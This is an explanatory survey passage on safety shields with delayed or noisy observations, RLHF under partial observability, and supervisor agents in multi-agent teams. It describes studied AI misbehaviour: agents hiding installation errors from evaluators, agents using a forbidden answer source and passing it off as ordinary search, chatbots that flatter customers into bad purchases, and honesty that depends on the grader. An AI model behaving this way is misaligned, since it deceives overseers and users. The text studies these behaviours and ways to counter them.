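Cano Córdoba and colleagues point out that playing a game with observations delayed by δ steps amounts to choosing each action δ steps in advance. A single shield therefore faces the same problem whether the delay is in sensing or in acting.

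### A gap that may have closed

Suppose a shielded car slowly follows another car, and the gap between them must be at least 3 metres at the end of every step. In each step, the car ahead can close the gap by up to 1 metre, for instance by rolling backwards. The shielded car can then move up to 2 metres forwards or backwards. The last observed gap is 5 metres, and the shielded car has not moved since.

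If the observation is *k* steps old, the gap may have shrunk to 5 − *k* metres. The largest approach that is safe in every case is therefore (5 − *k*) − 3 = 2 − *k* metres.

| Age of the observation | Smallest possible gap now | Largest safe approach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 5 metres | 2 metres |
| 1 step | 4 metres | 1 metre |
| 2 steps | 3 metres | None |
| 3 steps | 2 metres | None, and the car must back away by 1 metre |

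The shielded car can hold the gap at 3 metres afterwards because it can back away faster than the other car can approach. A car at normal speed cannot do this, so its shield must also allow for braking distances.

The shield must also account for the car's own movements since the observation. If the observation is one step old and the car moved 1 metre closer during that step, the gap may now be only 3 metres, so the shield does not let the car approach any further. A shield with no record of that move would have to assume the largest possible one, 2 metres, and order the car to back away.

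If the car ahead has not moved, the gap is still 5 metres, and the shield with two-step-old data has forbidden a harmless approach of 2 metres. The shield has to be this cautious to keep its guarantee when its information is late.

With a long enough delay, even a cautious shield cannot guarantee safety. Suppose the cars belong to a convoy and the gap must also stay at or below 7 metres to keep them in radio range. The car ahead can now close or widen the gap by 1 metre a step. After two steps, a gap that measured 5 metres may be anything from 3 to 7, so the shielded car has to stay exactly where it is. After three steps, the gap may be anything from 2 to 8 metres, a range of 6 metres, but the permitted band is only 4 metres wide. Moving the shielded car shifts the whole range without narrowing it, so no action is safe in every case. The same is true whatever gap the car last observed, so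 no safe policy exists with a delay of three steps. A more capable driver would not help, and the convoy would need fresher data, a more predictable lead car or a wider band.

### Choosing among the safe actions

When a post-shield rejects an action, it often has several safe ones to put in its place. A poor choice can leave the agent in a position where the shield soon has to intervene again. Cano Córdoba and colleagues compare two ways of scoring the states that an action might lead to:

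- Robustness is the number of steps on the shortest path from the state to a forbidden one.
- Controllability is the longest delay under which the agent can still be kept safe from that state, up to a chosen maximum.

Since the current state is unknown, the shield averages each action's score over all the states the agent may be in and picks the action with the highest average.

The robustness and controllability scores can differ widely. The thesis includes a game in which a state is only a fixed number of steps from danger but can be kept safe under an arbitrarily long delay. Similarly, a car parked at the edge of a cliff is one bad move from disaster, but keeping the brake on is always safe and requires no observation. In the experiments, however, both scores usually led to the same action. Robustness takes much less computation, because controllability requires solving the game for every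 delay up to the maximum.

Neither score accounts for whether the replacement action helps the agent with its task. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes a shield that chooses among safe actions by simulating the outcome of each and estimating the agent's later reward. In the paper's gridworlds, looking a few steps ahead could be enough to find the best route. The shield was not designed for delayed observations, which would require it to simulate from every state the agent might be in.

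### The price of delay in simulation

Cano Córdoba and colleagues ran their driving experiments in CARLA, an open-source simulator. They used a more reckless version of its standard automatic driver, with shields that maximise robustness. Each step lasted half a second, so the longest delay they tested, three steps, was 1.5 seconds.

In one scenario, the shielded car and another car approached an intersection without traffic lights, and the shield received late information about the other car. The model recorded each car's distance from the crossing in 2-metre increments, up to 100 metres, and its speed in whole metres per second, up to 20. This gives over a million combinations for two cars. Computing the shield took 13 seconds for a delay of one time step and 167 seconds for a delay of three.

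The shield braked continuously until the danger was over when its information was current, but with older information it began braking earlier and often switched on and off several times during one approach. It braked because the other car might have sped up, released the brake when a later observation showed that it hadn't, and then had to account for the next worst case. Cano Córdoba and colleagues varied the cars' positions and speeds and report that the shields prevented a collision every time, but they do not say how many runs they made.

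The other driving scenario had pedestrians near a crosswalk. In the model, a pedestrian could move 1 metre in any direction per step, so after three steps a pedestrian could be 3 metres closer to the car than in the last observation. As in the intersection, longer delays made the shield brake earlier, and the car never violated the safety rule.

The clearest measurements of lost performance come from a simpler world, a grid with dead ends where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it. The robot moves faster than the child and must never collide with them, but the shield receives the child's position late. Each game lasted 2,000 steps, and the figures are averages over 100 games.

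| Delay | Treasures (robustness) | Treasures (controllability) | Interventions (robustness) | Interventions (controllability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 42.5 | 41.3 | 90.9 | 85.0 |
| 1 step | 34.3 | 33.9 | 107.5 | 95.9 |
| 2 steps | 31.5 | 31.8 | 114.1 | 106.9 |
| 3 steps | 26.8 | 27.5 | 122.0 | 122.7 |

With the robustness shield, a delay of three steps reduced the number of treasures the robot collected by 37% and increased interventions by 34%. About half of the loss in treasures came with the first step of delay. Interventions were rare throughout, rising from 4.5% of steps to 6.1%, but they had a large effect because the shield kept the robot further from the child's last known position, and therefore away from any treasure nearby. The controllability shield intervened less often at short delays, but this advantage had disappeared by three steps.

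These experiments measure the drawbacks of allowing for delay, but not how many collisions the extra caution prevents, because they don't include an ordinary shield running on delayed data.

### When the model or the delay bound is wrong

The guarantee is proved for the model, and Cano Córdoba warns that it is only as good as the model's description of the real world. In the gap example, it can fail if the shield was built for a delay of one step but an observation takes two. The shield receives a reading of 5 metres and allows an approach of 1 metre. The true gap may already be down to 3 metres, so the approach would leave only 2.

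The shield may also underestimate how fast the other car can close the gap. If the car ahead can close 1.5 metres a step instead of 1, a gap that measured 5 metres may be down to 2 after two steps, while the shield calculates that it is at least 3. The error grows with every step of delay. Delay therefore makes a shield more dependent on the accuracy of its model, because the shield needs the model to estimate the present gap, which it could measure with fresh data, as well as to predict the future.

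The method also assumes that observations arrive in order. This rules out the mixture of old and new reports that caused the deadlock detector's error, but a real network must be designed to deliver observations in order.

In CARLA, Cano Córdoba and colleagues left a safety margin by overestimating acceleration and underestimating braking power. Even so, in the pedestrian scenario the game sometimes reached states where the shield had no safe action. They attribute this to errors from dividing continuous motion into discrete steps. No violation followed, but in those states the theorem no longer guaranteed the pedestrian's safety, and the outcome depended on the margin and on what the pedestrian did.

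If nobody has modelled an agent's surroundings in advance, the designer has to learn the model from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a single best estimate of the model contains statistical errors, which undermine the shield's guarantee. It proposes learning a range of models consistent with the data and building a shield that is safe for all of them. The guarantee then holds with a stated confidence, and the shield becomes less restrictive as more data narrow the range.

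### When observations may be wrong

The delayed shield assumes that observations are accurate, even if they are old. A neural network that estimates the state from camera images is sometimes wrong, which makes it much harder to ensure safety in every possible state. If the network occasionally confuses almost any two positions, almost every state remains possible after every observation.

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) ran into this problem with a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. They tried an earlier shield by Carr and colleagues, which considers which states are possible but not how likely they are. The shield could not guarantee safety from any starting point, so it blocked nearly every run at the first step.

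Their own shield maintains a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state based on the observations so far. The belief depends on how often the camera makes each kind of mistake, which the designer can only estimate from a limited number of labelled images. The shield therefore uses a range for each error rate and tracks all the beliefs these ranges permit. It allows an action only if the action has at least a chosen probability, β, of being safe under every one of those beliefs.

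In their worked example there are two states, and the shield initially gives state 1 a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The camera then reports a signal that appears with probability 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. In the worst case, the probability of state 1 is now

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13 ≈ 0.54.

In the best case, it is 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1 and β is 0.6, the shield blocks it. A shield that used the midpoint of each range would calculate a probability of about 0.73 and allow the action.

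Scarbro and Mangal tested the shields on 200 simulated runs per setting. They counted a run as failed if the system entered an unsafe state, and as stuck if the shield blocked every action. With each shield at the setting that gave it the fewest failures, the runway shield that used ranges failed in 25.5% of runs and got stuck in 21.5%. The version that used single estimates failed in 35.5% and got stuck in 15.5%. In a harder task, where a robot had to avoid obstacles using only three different observations, using ranges cut failures from 16% to 6% of runs but raised the share of stuck runs from 52% to 80%.

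More careful reasoning did not always improve results. In a task where a vehicle had to avoid obstacles without running out of fuel, a simple shield that used only the current observation completed about 97% of runs. A shield that approximated the full set of beliefs by sampling prevented every failure, but the vehicle got stuck in every run.

The guarantee is also weaker than the one from a game. If the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H, where γ is the minimum probability that an action approved for the true state keeps the system safe for one more step. On the runway, γ was 1 and a run lasted 20 steps. Even with β at 0.95, the highest value tested, the guaranteed minimum probability of a safe run is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, though the actual probability may be much higher. The guarantee does not apply if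 the camera's error rates drift outside the estimated ranges during use.

Cano Córdoba shows that small risks can add up in a similar way even when the shield has perfect information about the state. The shields in the thesis allow an action if the chance of avoiding harm afterwards, assuming the best possible choices from then on, is at least a fraction λ of the best chance available. Suppose one action has a 1% chance of causing harm and otherwise returns the agent to where it started, while another carries a single small risk and then takes the agent out of danger for good. With λ at 0.99, the shield allows the first action every time. An agent that keeps choosing it has a 63% chance of causing harm within 100 steps and is certain to cause harm eventually. A limit on the agent's total risk would rule this out, but such a limit applies to the agent's behaviour across all possible runs.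 A shield that checks each action separately cannot enforce it without a different definition of safety.

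## Training an AI on the judgement of someone who sees only part of its work

The shields in the driving experiments corrected a reckless driver's actions one at a time, but the driver stayed as reckless as before. AI developers often train a system on its supervisor's verdicts instead, so the supervisor's blind spots affect how the system behaves from then on.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person, the evaluator, picks the better output from each of many pairs the system has produced. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The developers then train the system, by trial and error, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all used versions of this method, sometimes with another AI model as the evaluator.

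If the system only answers questions, the evaluator can at least read the whole answer, but an agent that searches the web, runs commands or edits files does much of its work out of the evaluator's sight.

### Maximising how the work looks

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this situation mathematically. In their model, a run of the system is a sequence of states s, and G(s) is its true value to the evaluator. The evaluator sees only the observations O(s) and forms a belief about what happened. This belief, B(s′ | O(s)), gives a probability to each sequence s′ that might have occurred. The run's apparent value is the average of the true values under that belief:

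G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all s′.

Two runs that look the same have the same apparent value, however much their true values differ. When comparing runs s and t, the evaluator prefers s with probability

σ(β(G_obs(s) − G_obs(t))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The number β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the run that looks better. Given enough comparisons, RLHF can recover the differences in apparent value from these probabilities. But standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it treats apparent value as true value. If π is the system's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, the developers want to maximise J(π), but the training maximises J_obs(π):

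J(π) = E[G(s)] and J_obs(π) = E[G_obs(s)], averaged over the runs that π produces.

The evaluator can misjudge a run in either direction. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of a run as the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which the true value exceeds the apparent value, or zero. They then define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

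- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy, and a higher J_obs. It looks better partly because the evaluator overrates it more.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy, but also a lower J. It gives the evaluator a fuller picture of its good work, at a real cost.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the whole hour on it. The adviser is better informed, but the research suffers because they have no time left to plan the next steps. Neither definition requires an intention to mislead, because both refer only to errors and values.

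Their theorem compares a truly optimal policy π* with a policy π_obs that is optimal according to RLHF. If each state always produces the same observation, π* does not maximise J_obs, and π_obs does not maximise J, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The result follows from the definitions. For any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. Moving from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J grows. That can happen only if the overestimation error rises or the underestimation error falls.

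The theorem is about optimal policies, so it does not directly apply to a system whose training stops early. It also assumes a simplified evaluator who has a fixed belief and weighs every possible sequence of events correctly. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption generous and expect real evaluators to do at least as badly.

### An agent that can hide its errors

In one example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that depends on them. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, while a failed CUDA installation loses 5. The agent can add a short instruction to its command that discards any error message, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. A successful one appears in the log either way. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so they lose 6 points instead of 5.

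Suppose the drivers are installed and the log contains nothing about CUDA. The agent may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or it may have hidden a failure, for a total of 1 − 6 = −5. An evaluator who considers the two equally likely would value this log at −2, and a log with a visible failure at 1 − 5 = −4. The hidden failure is therefore the worst outcome, yet it looks better to the evaluator than a visible one.

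The table gives the average value of each of the agent's three options after it installs the drivers. In the first case, CUDA installs successfully half the time and the evaluator's suspicion of a hidden failure is 50%. In the second, success is rare and suspicion is high.

| Option | True value (50% success) | Apparent value (50% suspicion) | True value (10% success) | Apparent value (90% suspicion) |
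|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent should install CUDA and log any errors, but hiding them (deceptive inflation) looks better to the evaluator by a full point. The evaluator can prevent this only by being more than 5/6 (about 83%) sure that a missing message means a hidden failure. Above that level, the silent log looks worse than the error message, and RLHF selects the right policy.

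In the second case, no level of suspicion produces the right policy. The installation fails nine times out of ten, so the agent should stop without attempting it. But stopping produces the same silent log as a hidden failure. Hiding errors always looks better to the evaluator than stopping, because it leads either to that same log or to a visible success. If suspicion is below 83%, RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors. Above 83%, it teaches the agent to attempt the installation in full view, because a visible failure then looks better than a silent log. This is overjustification, and it loses 3.5 points of true reward.

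In a second example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default settings log only failures, so silence may now mean success. Suppose NumPy installs successfully half the time and a detailed log carries a 1-point penalty. An evaluator who thinks silence has more than a 30% chance of meaning success teaches the agent to skip the installation and still get credit. A less trusting evaluator teaches it to produce unwanted detailed logs. The default installation is the best option, but neither evaluator rates it highest.

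Lang and colleagues also ran the training procedure with simulated evaluators. In the CUDA example, the learned policy switched between hiding and logging exactly where the theory predicts. In the NumPy example, it differed from the prediction in four settings. These are toy problems with a few states, so the results confirm the calculation but don't show how often training has this effect on real language models.

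### Why training makes a blind spot worse

If nobody trains the agent on the evaluator's verdicts, the evaluator's blind spot is only a gap in monitoring. Suppose the agent happens to discard error messages in one CUDA installation out of ten, and half of all installations fail. The evaluator misses a failure in 5% of installations. Training doesn't reward the agent for these misses, so they should not become more common.

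Training on the evaluator's verdicts rewards the agent whenever the evaluator misses a failure. Runs in which the agent discards the messages score higher on average, so each round of training makes the agent discard them more often, until it does so every time. The evaluator now misses a failure in 50% of runs, although the log is the same and the evaluator is just as careful. Training can reinforce discarding the messages as long as the agent tries it occasionally, even if the agent does not know that the evaluator has a blind spot.

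Training also makes the evaluator's belief outdated. A 50% suspicion that a silent log hides a failure may have been accurate when the agent often stopped after installing the drivers. Once the agent always attempts CUDA and discards the errors, every silent log hides a failure. An evaluator who noticed the change would value the silent log at −5, below a visible failure, and further training would favour honest logging again. More generally, Lang and colleagues show that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about it. They call this case unrealistic. The policy changes with every round of training, and the evaluator would have to keep up.

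*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of selection in small language models. The agents answered questions by searching, but also had access to a forbidden source that contained the correct answers. Before reinforcement learning, they used the forbidden source for fewer than 1% of questions. After training that rewarded only task success, all three models used it for more than 99%. The share of questions they answered correctly without it fell from 16–33% to zero. For 5% to 15% of questions, the trained agents also presented the forbidden answer as the result of an ordinary search.

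Training did not increase deception in every model. In role-playing tasks, where an agent could conceal its own mistakes or motives, the deception rate rose from 88% to 93% for one model, but fell from 81% to 77% for another and from 69% to 31% for the largest. Li and colleagues' own figures therefore do not support their claim that training drove deception to nearly 100% in all their tasks. When an evaluator sees only part of an agent's work, training favours concealment only if it earns more reward than the honest alternatives the agent tries.

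One remedy is to give a second observer the full trajectory and use its findings to adjust the reward. Li and colleagues trained a monitor alongside the agent and required it to quote the suspicious behaviour and the evidence for it. A separate verifier checked each report before reducing the agent's reward. Use of the forbidden source fell to 0.0% for all three models, and they answered between 38% and 47% of questions correctly without it. With a fixed external monitor that gave only verdicts, use of the source remained at 100%, 99.7% and 37%.

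The penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains from the evaluator's error. In the first CUDA case, hiding errors looks better to the evaluator by 1 point on average, and half the installations fail. A monitor that catches every hidden failure must deduct more than 2 points per failure, and one that catches half must deduct more than 4 for each one it catches. False accusations also matter. When Li and colleagues removed the check that the quoted evidence existed, the verifier approved about half of the false claims, and the agent went back to using the forbidden source for 99.9% of questions.

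Reinforcement learning may also make a model's honesty depend more on what it expects the evaluator to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares early and late versions of a model from the same training process. The researchers gave copies of each version opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewarded honesty or completing the task. The early version broke an explicit promise in 40% of cases under one belief and 24% under the other. The gap was much wider for the late version, which broke the promise in 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. If this pattern is general, a model's good behaviour under a well-designed grader is weak evidence of how it would behave under a poor one.

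### When the blind spots are known

If the developers know what the evaluator can't see and how the evaluator fills in the missing parts, they can try to correct for it. The training procedure then searches for true values of the runs that would have led this evaluator to give these ratings, rather than treating each rating as a run's true value. Lang and colleagues prove exactly when this correction is enough.

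The ratings can't distinguish the true values from an alternative set if the differences between them average to zero under the evaluator's belief, for every possible observation. The alternative values must also be sums of rewards assigned to individual states. The remaining ambiguity is the set ker B ∩ im Γ, which contains the differences that the belief matrix B maps to zero and that the matrix Γ can produce from state rewards. If this set contains only zero, the ratings determine the true values up to a constant, which doesn't affect the choice of policy.

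The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though a silent success and an early stop look identical. The evaluator can find the value of Python by comparing a visible NumPy failure after installing Python with a visible failure without Python. That value determines what stopping after Python is worth. Suppose it is worth 1, and an evaluator with 90% trust gives the silent log an apparent value of 5.5. A silent success must then be worth 6, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.5.

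In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent was discarding error messages, so the developers can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the ratings. If the evaluator considers both equally likely, an average of 10 points could mean 10 for each, or 0 for a success with errors logged and 20 for one with errors discarded. More ratings from the same view can't show which set of values is right. An agent trained on the second set would hide its errors, even though the developers had modelled the evaluator correctly.

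Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of their examples in which standard RLHF had learned the wrong policy. It led to the right policy in three, but in the fourth the agent still hid its errors. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successes, and they attribute that success to luck. They also construct a case in which some of the values consistent with the ratings lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the blind spot.

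Random noise can be less harmful than missing information. Lang and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons determine the true values if the noisy observations still carry enough information to recover the underlying probabilities, and if the evaluator reasons correctly and doesn't rule out any sequence in advance.

Even without ambiguity, the developers need to know the evaluator's beliefs. Small errors in modelling these beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered values, but beliefs differ between people, and nobody has beliefs about every detail of a complex computer system. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes telling the model during training, in plain language, how reliable each piece of feedback is. In deployment, developers would tell the model that a highly reliable monitor is watching, in the hope that it will behave as such a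 monitor would want. This still requires knowing which feedback is unreliable, but not specifying what each evaluator believes.

### Rating the work after seeing its consequences

A shield has to act before the harm occurs, so any delay is a disadvantage. An evaluator whose verdicts serve only for training can wait until the agent has carried out the action and watch the short-term consequences before rating it. Any data that the training process could use can also go to the evaluator. The evaluator still has to predict the long-term effects, but it has less to guess because it has already seen the short-term ones.

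Waiting helps only if a later event distinguishes the possibilities. In the CUDA example, checking later whether CUDA works would not be enough, because it doesn't work after either an early stop or a hidden failure. But if a failed installation leaves damaged files that crash another program the next day, the crash reveals the failure. An evaluator who waited for the crash would give the hidden failure its true value of −5. Hiding errors would then be worth 3 on average and logging them 3.5, so training would favour logging.

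Nobody should take a dangerous action just to see what it does. When an evaluator compares two actions, often only one can be carried out, so the evaluator has to guess how the other would have turned out. A simulation avoids both problems if it is accurate enough.

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used simulated consequences to train chatbots that advise customers. In their main task, a customer with a particular requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, chooses among three products. The chatbot can see the full list of features, but the customer has to ask about them. Standard RLHF collects a rating at the end of the conversation. Under RLHS, the customer decides what to buy and a language model simulates the outcome before the evaluator rates the chatbot.

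This setting adds a problem that Lang and colleagues deliberately left out. They assume that the evaluator's observations depend only on the state of the world, but here the chatbot writes most of what the customer sees. If it falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the customer expects more and gives a higher immediate rating. The simulation doesn't take the conversation as input, so the chatbot can't influence it by exaggerating. The chatbot may still influence which product the customer buys, but the outcome then depends on the product.

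Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by its real usefulness to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1. They trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 comparisons, with Llama-3.1-70B playing the customer and simulating the outcomes. Satisfaction ratings ran from −1 to 1.

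| When the evaluator rated the chatbot | Satisfaction | Real usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings produced a chatbot that customers rated highly but that usually led them to a bad purchase. Training on ratings given after seeing simulated outcomes lowered satisfaction but made the advice useful on average. When the smaller model simulated the outcomes, the simulations were less accurate, but most of the improvement remained.

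In a separate experiment, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people to try two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on feedback given with hindsight. Participants at first gave the two almost the same average rating, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5, so a supervisor who saw only those ratings could not have told them apart. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the first chatbot's average fell to 2.65, while the second's stayed at 3.71. The regret rate, meaning the share of buyers who chose to return the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

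The effects also extended beyond the shopping task. The original Llama-3-8B scored 57% on a test of whether a model can recognise made-up answers to questions. Training on immediate ratings in the shopping task alone lowered the score to 50%, while training with hindsight left it nearly unchanged at 58%.

Simulated hindsight depends on the accuracy of the simulation. The chatbot can't introduce errors into the simulation by talking, but training can still exploit errors that are already there. For example, if the simulating model wrongly represents a brand as reliable, the chatbot gets good ratings for recommending it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, multi-stage processes may need more elaborate simulation. They also trained only two small models, from 2023 and 2024, on tasks with a clear right answer, so the size of the effect in today's agents is uncertain.

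The evaluator should wait longer when consequences appear more slowly. Liang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the error in comparing two policies is at most γ^(N+1)·R/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before and R is the most that the reward per step can vary. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total value can be at most 10. The error may be as large as 3.1 after 10 steps, but is below 0.05 after 50. If the distant future matters more, γ is closer to 1 and the evaluator has to wait much longer.

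Training on real outcomes avoids the errors of a simulation. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training a model to forecast events from the information available at the time, with a reward that depends on what later happened. Another language model may help decide whether the event occurred, using evidence that did not exist when the forecaster made its prediction. Developers can use past events to avoid waiting for outcomes, provided they keep later information from the forecaster. An agent's own actions are harder to rate this way, because their consequences appear only after someone has let the agent act.

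## A supervising agent inside a team of language-model agents

A developer who cannot wait to see the consequences of a system's work can put a supervisor inside the system to check the work as it happens. Many agent systems are now teams in which a manager agent splits a task into parts, gives each part to a subordinate agent and assembles the results. The agents may all run on the same language model, but they have different instructions, tools and contexts. An agent's context is the text its model receives as input when producing the next step. One agent may be able to search the web and another to run code, and neither has access to what the other has read unless that text is added to its own context.

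Suppose a company asks such a team how much it will cost to ship 50 pallets. The manager asks a search agent for the price per pallet. The search agent finds €840 on a carrier's website and reports "840". The manager passes this number to a calculation agent, which has instructions to treat every amount as dollars. The calculation agent multiplies 840 by 50 and returns $42,000. At $1.10 to the euro, the right answer is $46,200.

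The search agent found the correct price, the calculation agent followed its instructions and multiplied correctly, and the manager received a plausible total. The euro sign appeared only in the search agent's context and the dollar rule only in the calculation agent's, so a supervisor would have to see both contexts to find the mistake.

### A supervisor that steps in at risky moments

In *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a supervisor for teams like this and tested it mainly on Smolagent, an open-source agent framework. They wanted to stop agents from passing on mistakes and wasting tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write and providers charge for. They did not design it to catch agents that hide things, and their results are not evidence that it would.

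The supervisor has two layers. An ordinary program intercepts every step that any agent takes. The record of a step contains the agent's written reasoning, the tools it called, what the tools returned and any error message. The program then applies fixed rules, in this order, to decide whether to call the second layer, a language model:

1. A subordinate has finished its part and handed back a report.
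2. The step produced an explicit error.
3. The agent may be working inefficiently, because its recent tool calls were all identical or because it has taken a set number of steps. In the main test, the program looked at the last five calls and also asked for a review every eight steps.
4. A tool returned more than 3,000 characters.

If no rule applies, the step goes ahead and the language model never sees it.

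The model's input depends on the rule. Normally it gets the agent's name, the team's overall task, the agent's own task, a trace of the agent's recent actions and a summary of the latest step. It also gets a trace of the whole team's work, but only when it is judging inefficiency. When it has to shorten a long web page, it gets only the page and instructions not to guess what the agent needs from it.

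The model can approve the step, add a hint to what the agent has just observed, replace the observation with a corrected or shorter version, or send a question to another agent that checks facts or debugs code. After an error, it cannot approve the step and must choose one of the other responses. When the agent works inefficiently, the model may only approve the step or add a hint. For reports and long texts, its only option is replacement.

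The supervising agent can approve repetitive work because it is sometimes the quickest way to finish. Lin and colleagues tell the model to weigh letting the agent continue against making it start again. For example, an agent on page 10 of a 13-page table should continue, even if a search would have been faster at the start.

In one test question, an agent had to find which meat a company's blog mentioned in a story posted on 8 December 2022. The agent was paging through the blog, so the supervisor told it to search for the date. The next time the program flagged it, the supervisor approved what the agent was doing. When the agent returned its report, the supervisor cut the report to 3% of its original length, keeping the answer (bacon) and the sentence that supported it.

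### What the supervisor changed

The main test was GAIA, a set of questions at three levels of difficulty that typically require several steps and tools. The other benchmarks covered school mathematics with large numbers (GSM-hard), competition mathematics (AIME), short programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP) and reading comprehension (DROP). Lin and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for GAIA and the smaller Qwen3-32B for the rest. The table compares Smolagent with and without the supervisor, and the token counts include the tokens the supervisor used.

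| Benchmark | Success without | Success with | Tokens per task without | Tokens per task with | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, all levels | 50.9% | 50.9% | 528,000 | 371,000 | 30% |
| GAIA, level 1 | 62.3% | 62.3% | 299,000 | 258,000 | 13% |
| GAIA, level 2 | 53.5% | 51.2% | 620,000 | 405,000 | 35% |
| GAIA, level 3 | 19.2% | 26.9% | 691,000 | 489,000 | 29% |
| GSM-hard | 74.3% | 75.5% | 11,600 | 10,600 | 9% |
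| AIME | 30.0% | 36.7% | 59,100 | 48,000 | 19% |
| HumanEval | 92.1% | 92.7% | 40,900 | 31,200 | 24% |
| MBPP | 85.7% | 84.4% | 111,100 | 103,700 | 7% |
| DROP (score for matching the answer) | 81.1 | 79.8 | 12,000 | 11,300 | 6% |

The supervisor reduced token use on every benchmark, but success rose slightly on some and fell slightly on others. The gain on AIME was two more correct answers, which looks large as a percentage because the 2024 competition has only 30 problems. Lin and colleagues attribute some of the losses to the supervisor shortening texts too much.

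To see what each part contributed, they switched off one kind of intervention at a time on GAIA. Without the shortening of long texts, the token saving fell from 30% to 16%. Without error correction, the team saved slightly more tokens, 33%, but the success rate dropped from 50.9% to 47.9%. Removing the hints for inefficient agents lowered the success rate to 48.5%. Supervision that prevents mistakes therefore uses extra tokens, which the shortening offset in this system.

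The supervisor accounted for about 15% of all tokens used and lengthened each task by up to a minute and a half. Whether it reduces total token use depends on how wasteful the team was to begin with. Lin and colleagues also attached it to AWorld, a leaner framework, for 30 GAIA tasks that use especially many tokens. With this supervisor, AWorld used 37% fewer tokens than with its own supervising agent and got 36.7% of the tasks right instead of 30%. Compared with running AWorld without a supervisor, adding this one increased token use by 45% and the success rate by 13 points.

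The supervisor might well miss the pallet mistake. The calculation agent's step contains no error message, repetition or long text, so it would normally go through unread. If it were the eighth step, the model would review it, but only for efficiency. The search agent's report triggers the first rule, but the model's task is then to condense the report into a clean answer for the manager. It could preserve a euro sign if the report contained one, but it has no sign that a currency is missing, because it does not see the calculation agent's instructions.

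### Why the manager knows less than its subordinates

A manager usually can't read everything, though that would be the obvious remedy. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) explains why, using a theory that economists developed for employers and employees. In this theory, a principal delegates work to an agent who knows things the principal does not. The agency loss is the difference between the outcome the principal wanted and the one it gets.

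Economists distinguish two forms of the problem. Hidden information exists before the two sides make a deal, as when the seller of a used car knows about a defect and the buyer does not. Hidden action comes afterwards, as when an employer cannot see how hard an employee works. A manager agent would face hidden information if it assigned a task without knowing that the subordinate was unsuited to it, and hidden action if it could not see that the subordinate took a shortcut.

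Rauba and colleagues give three reasons why a manager agent lacks information that its subordinates have. First, each subordinate works from its own limited context, and the manager does not learn what the subordinate has read unless the subordinate reports it. Second, a subordinate's behaviour depends on its model's numerical parameters, which nobody can reliably translate into reasons. Third, a subordinate may reveal only part of its written reasoning, or explain a decision afterwards in a way that does not match how the decision was made.

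Sending the manager every web page, tool result and line of reasoning could in principle close the first of these gaps. But a human manager has limited time, and delegating a task makes little sense when checking it takes longer than doing it. Rauba and colleagues, writing in January 2026, note that language models could complete tasks that take a person about five hours, up from about 30 minutes a year earlier. They expect longer tasks to take longer to check.

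A language model reads much faster than a person, but it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If five subordinates each fill a context as large as the manager's, the manager can hold at most a fifth of their material at any moment. It could read the material in portions, but models tend to lose track of details in long texts.

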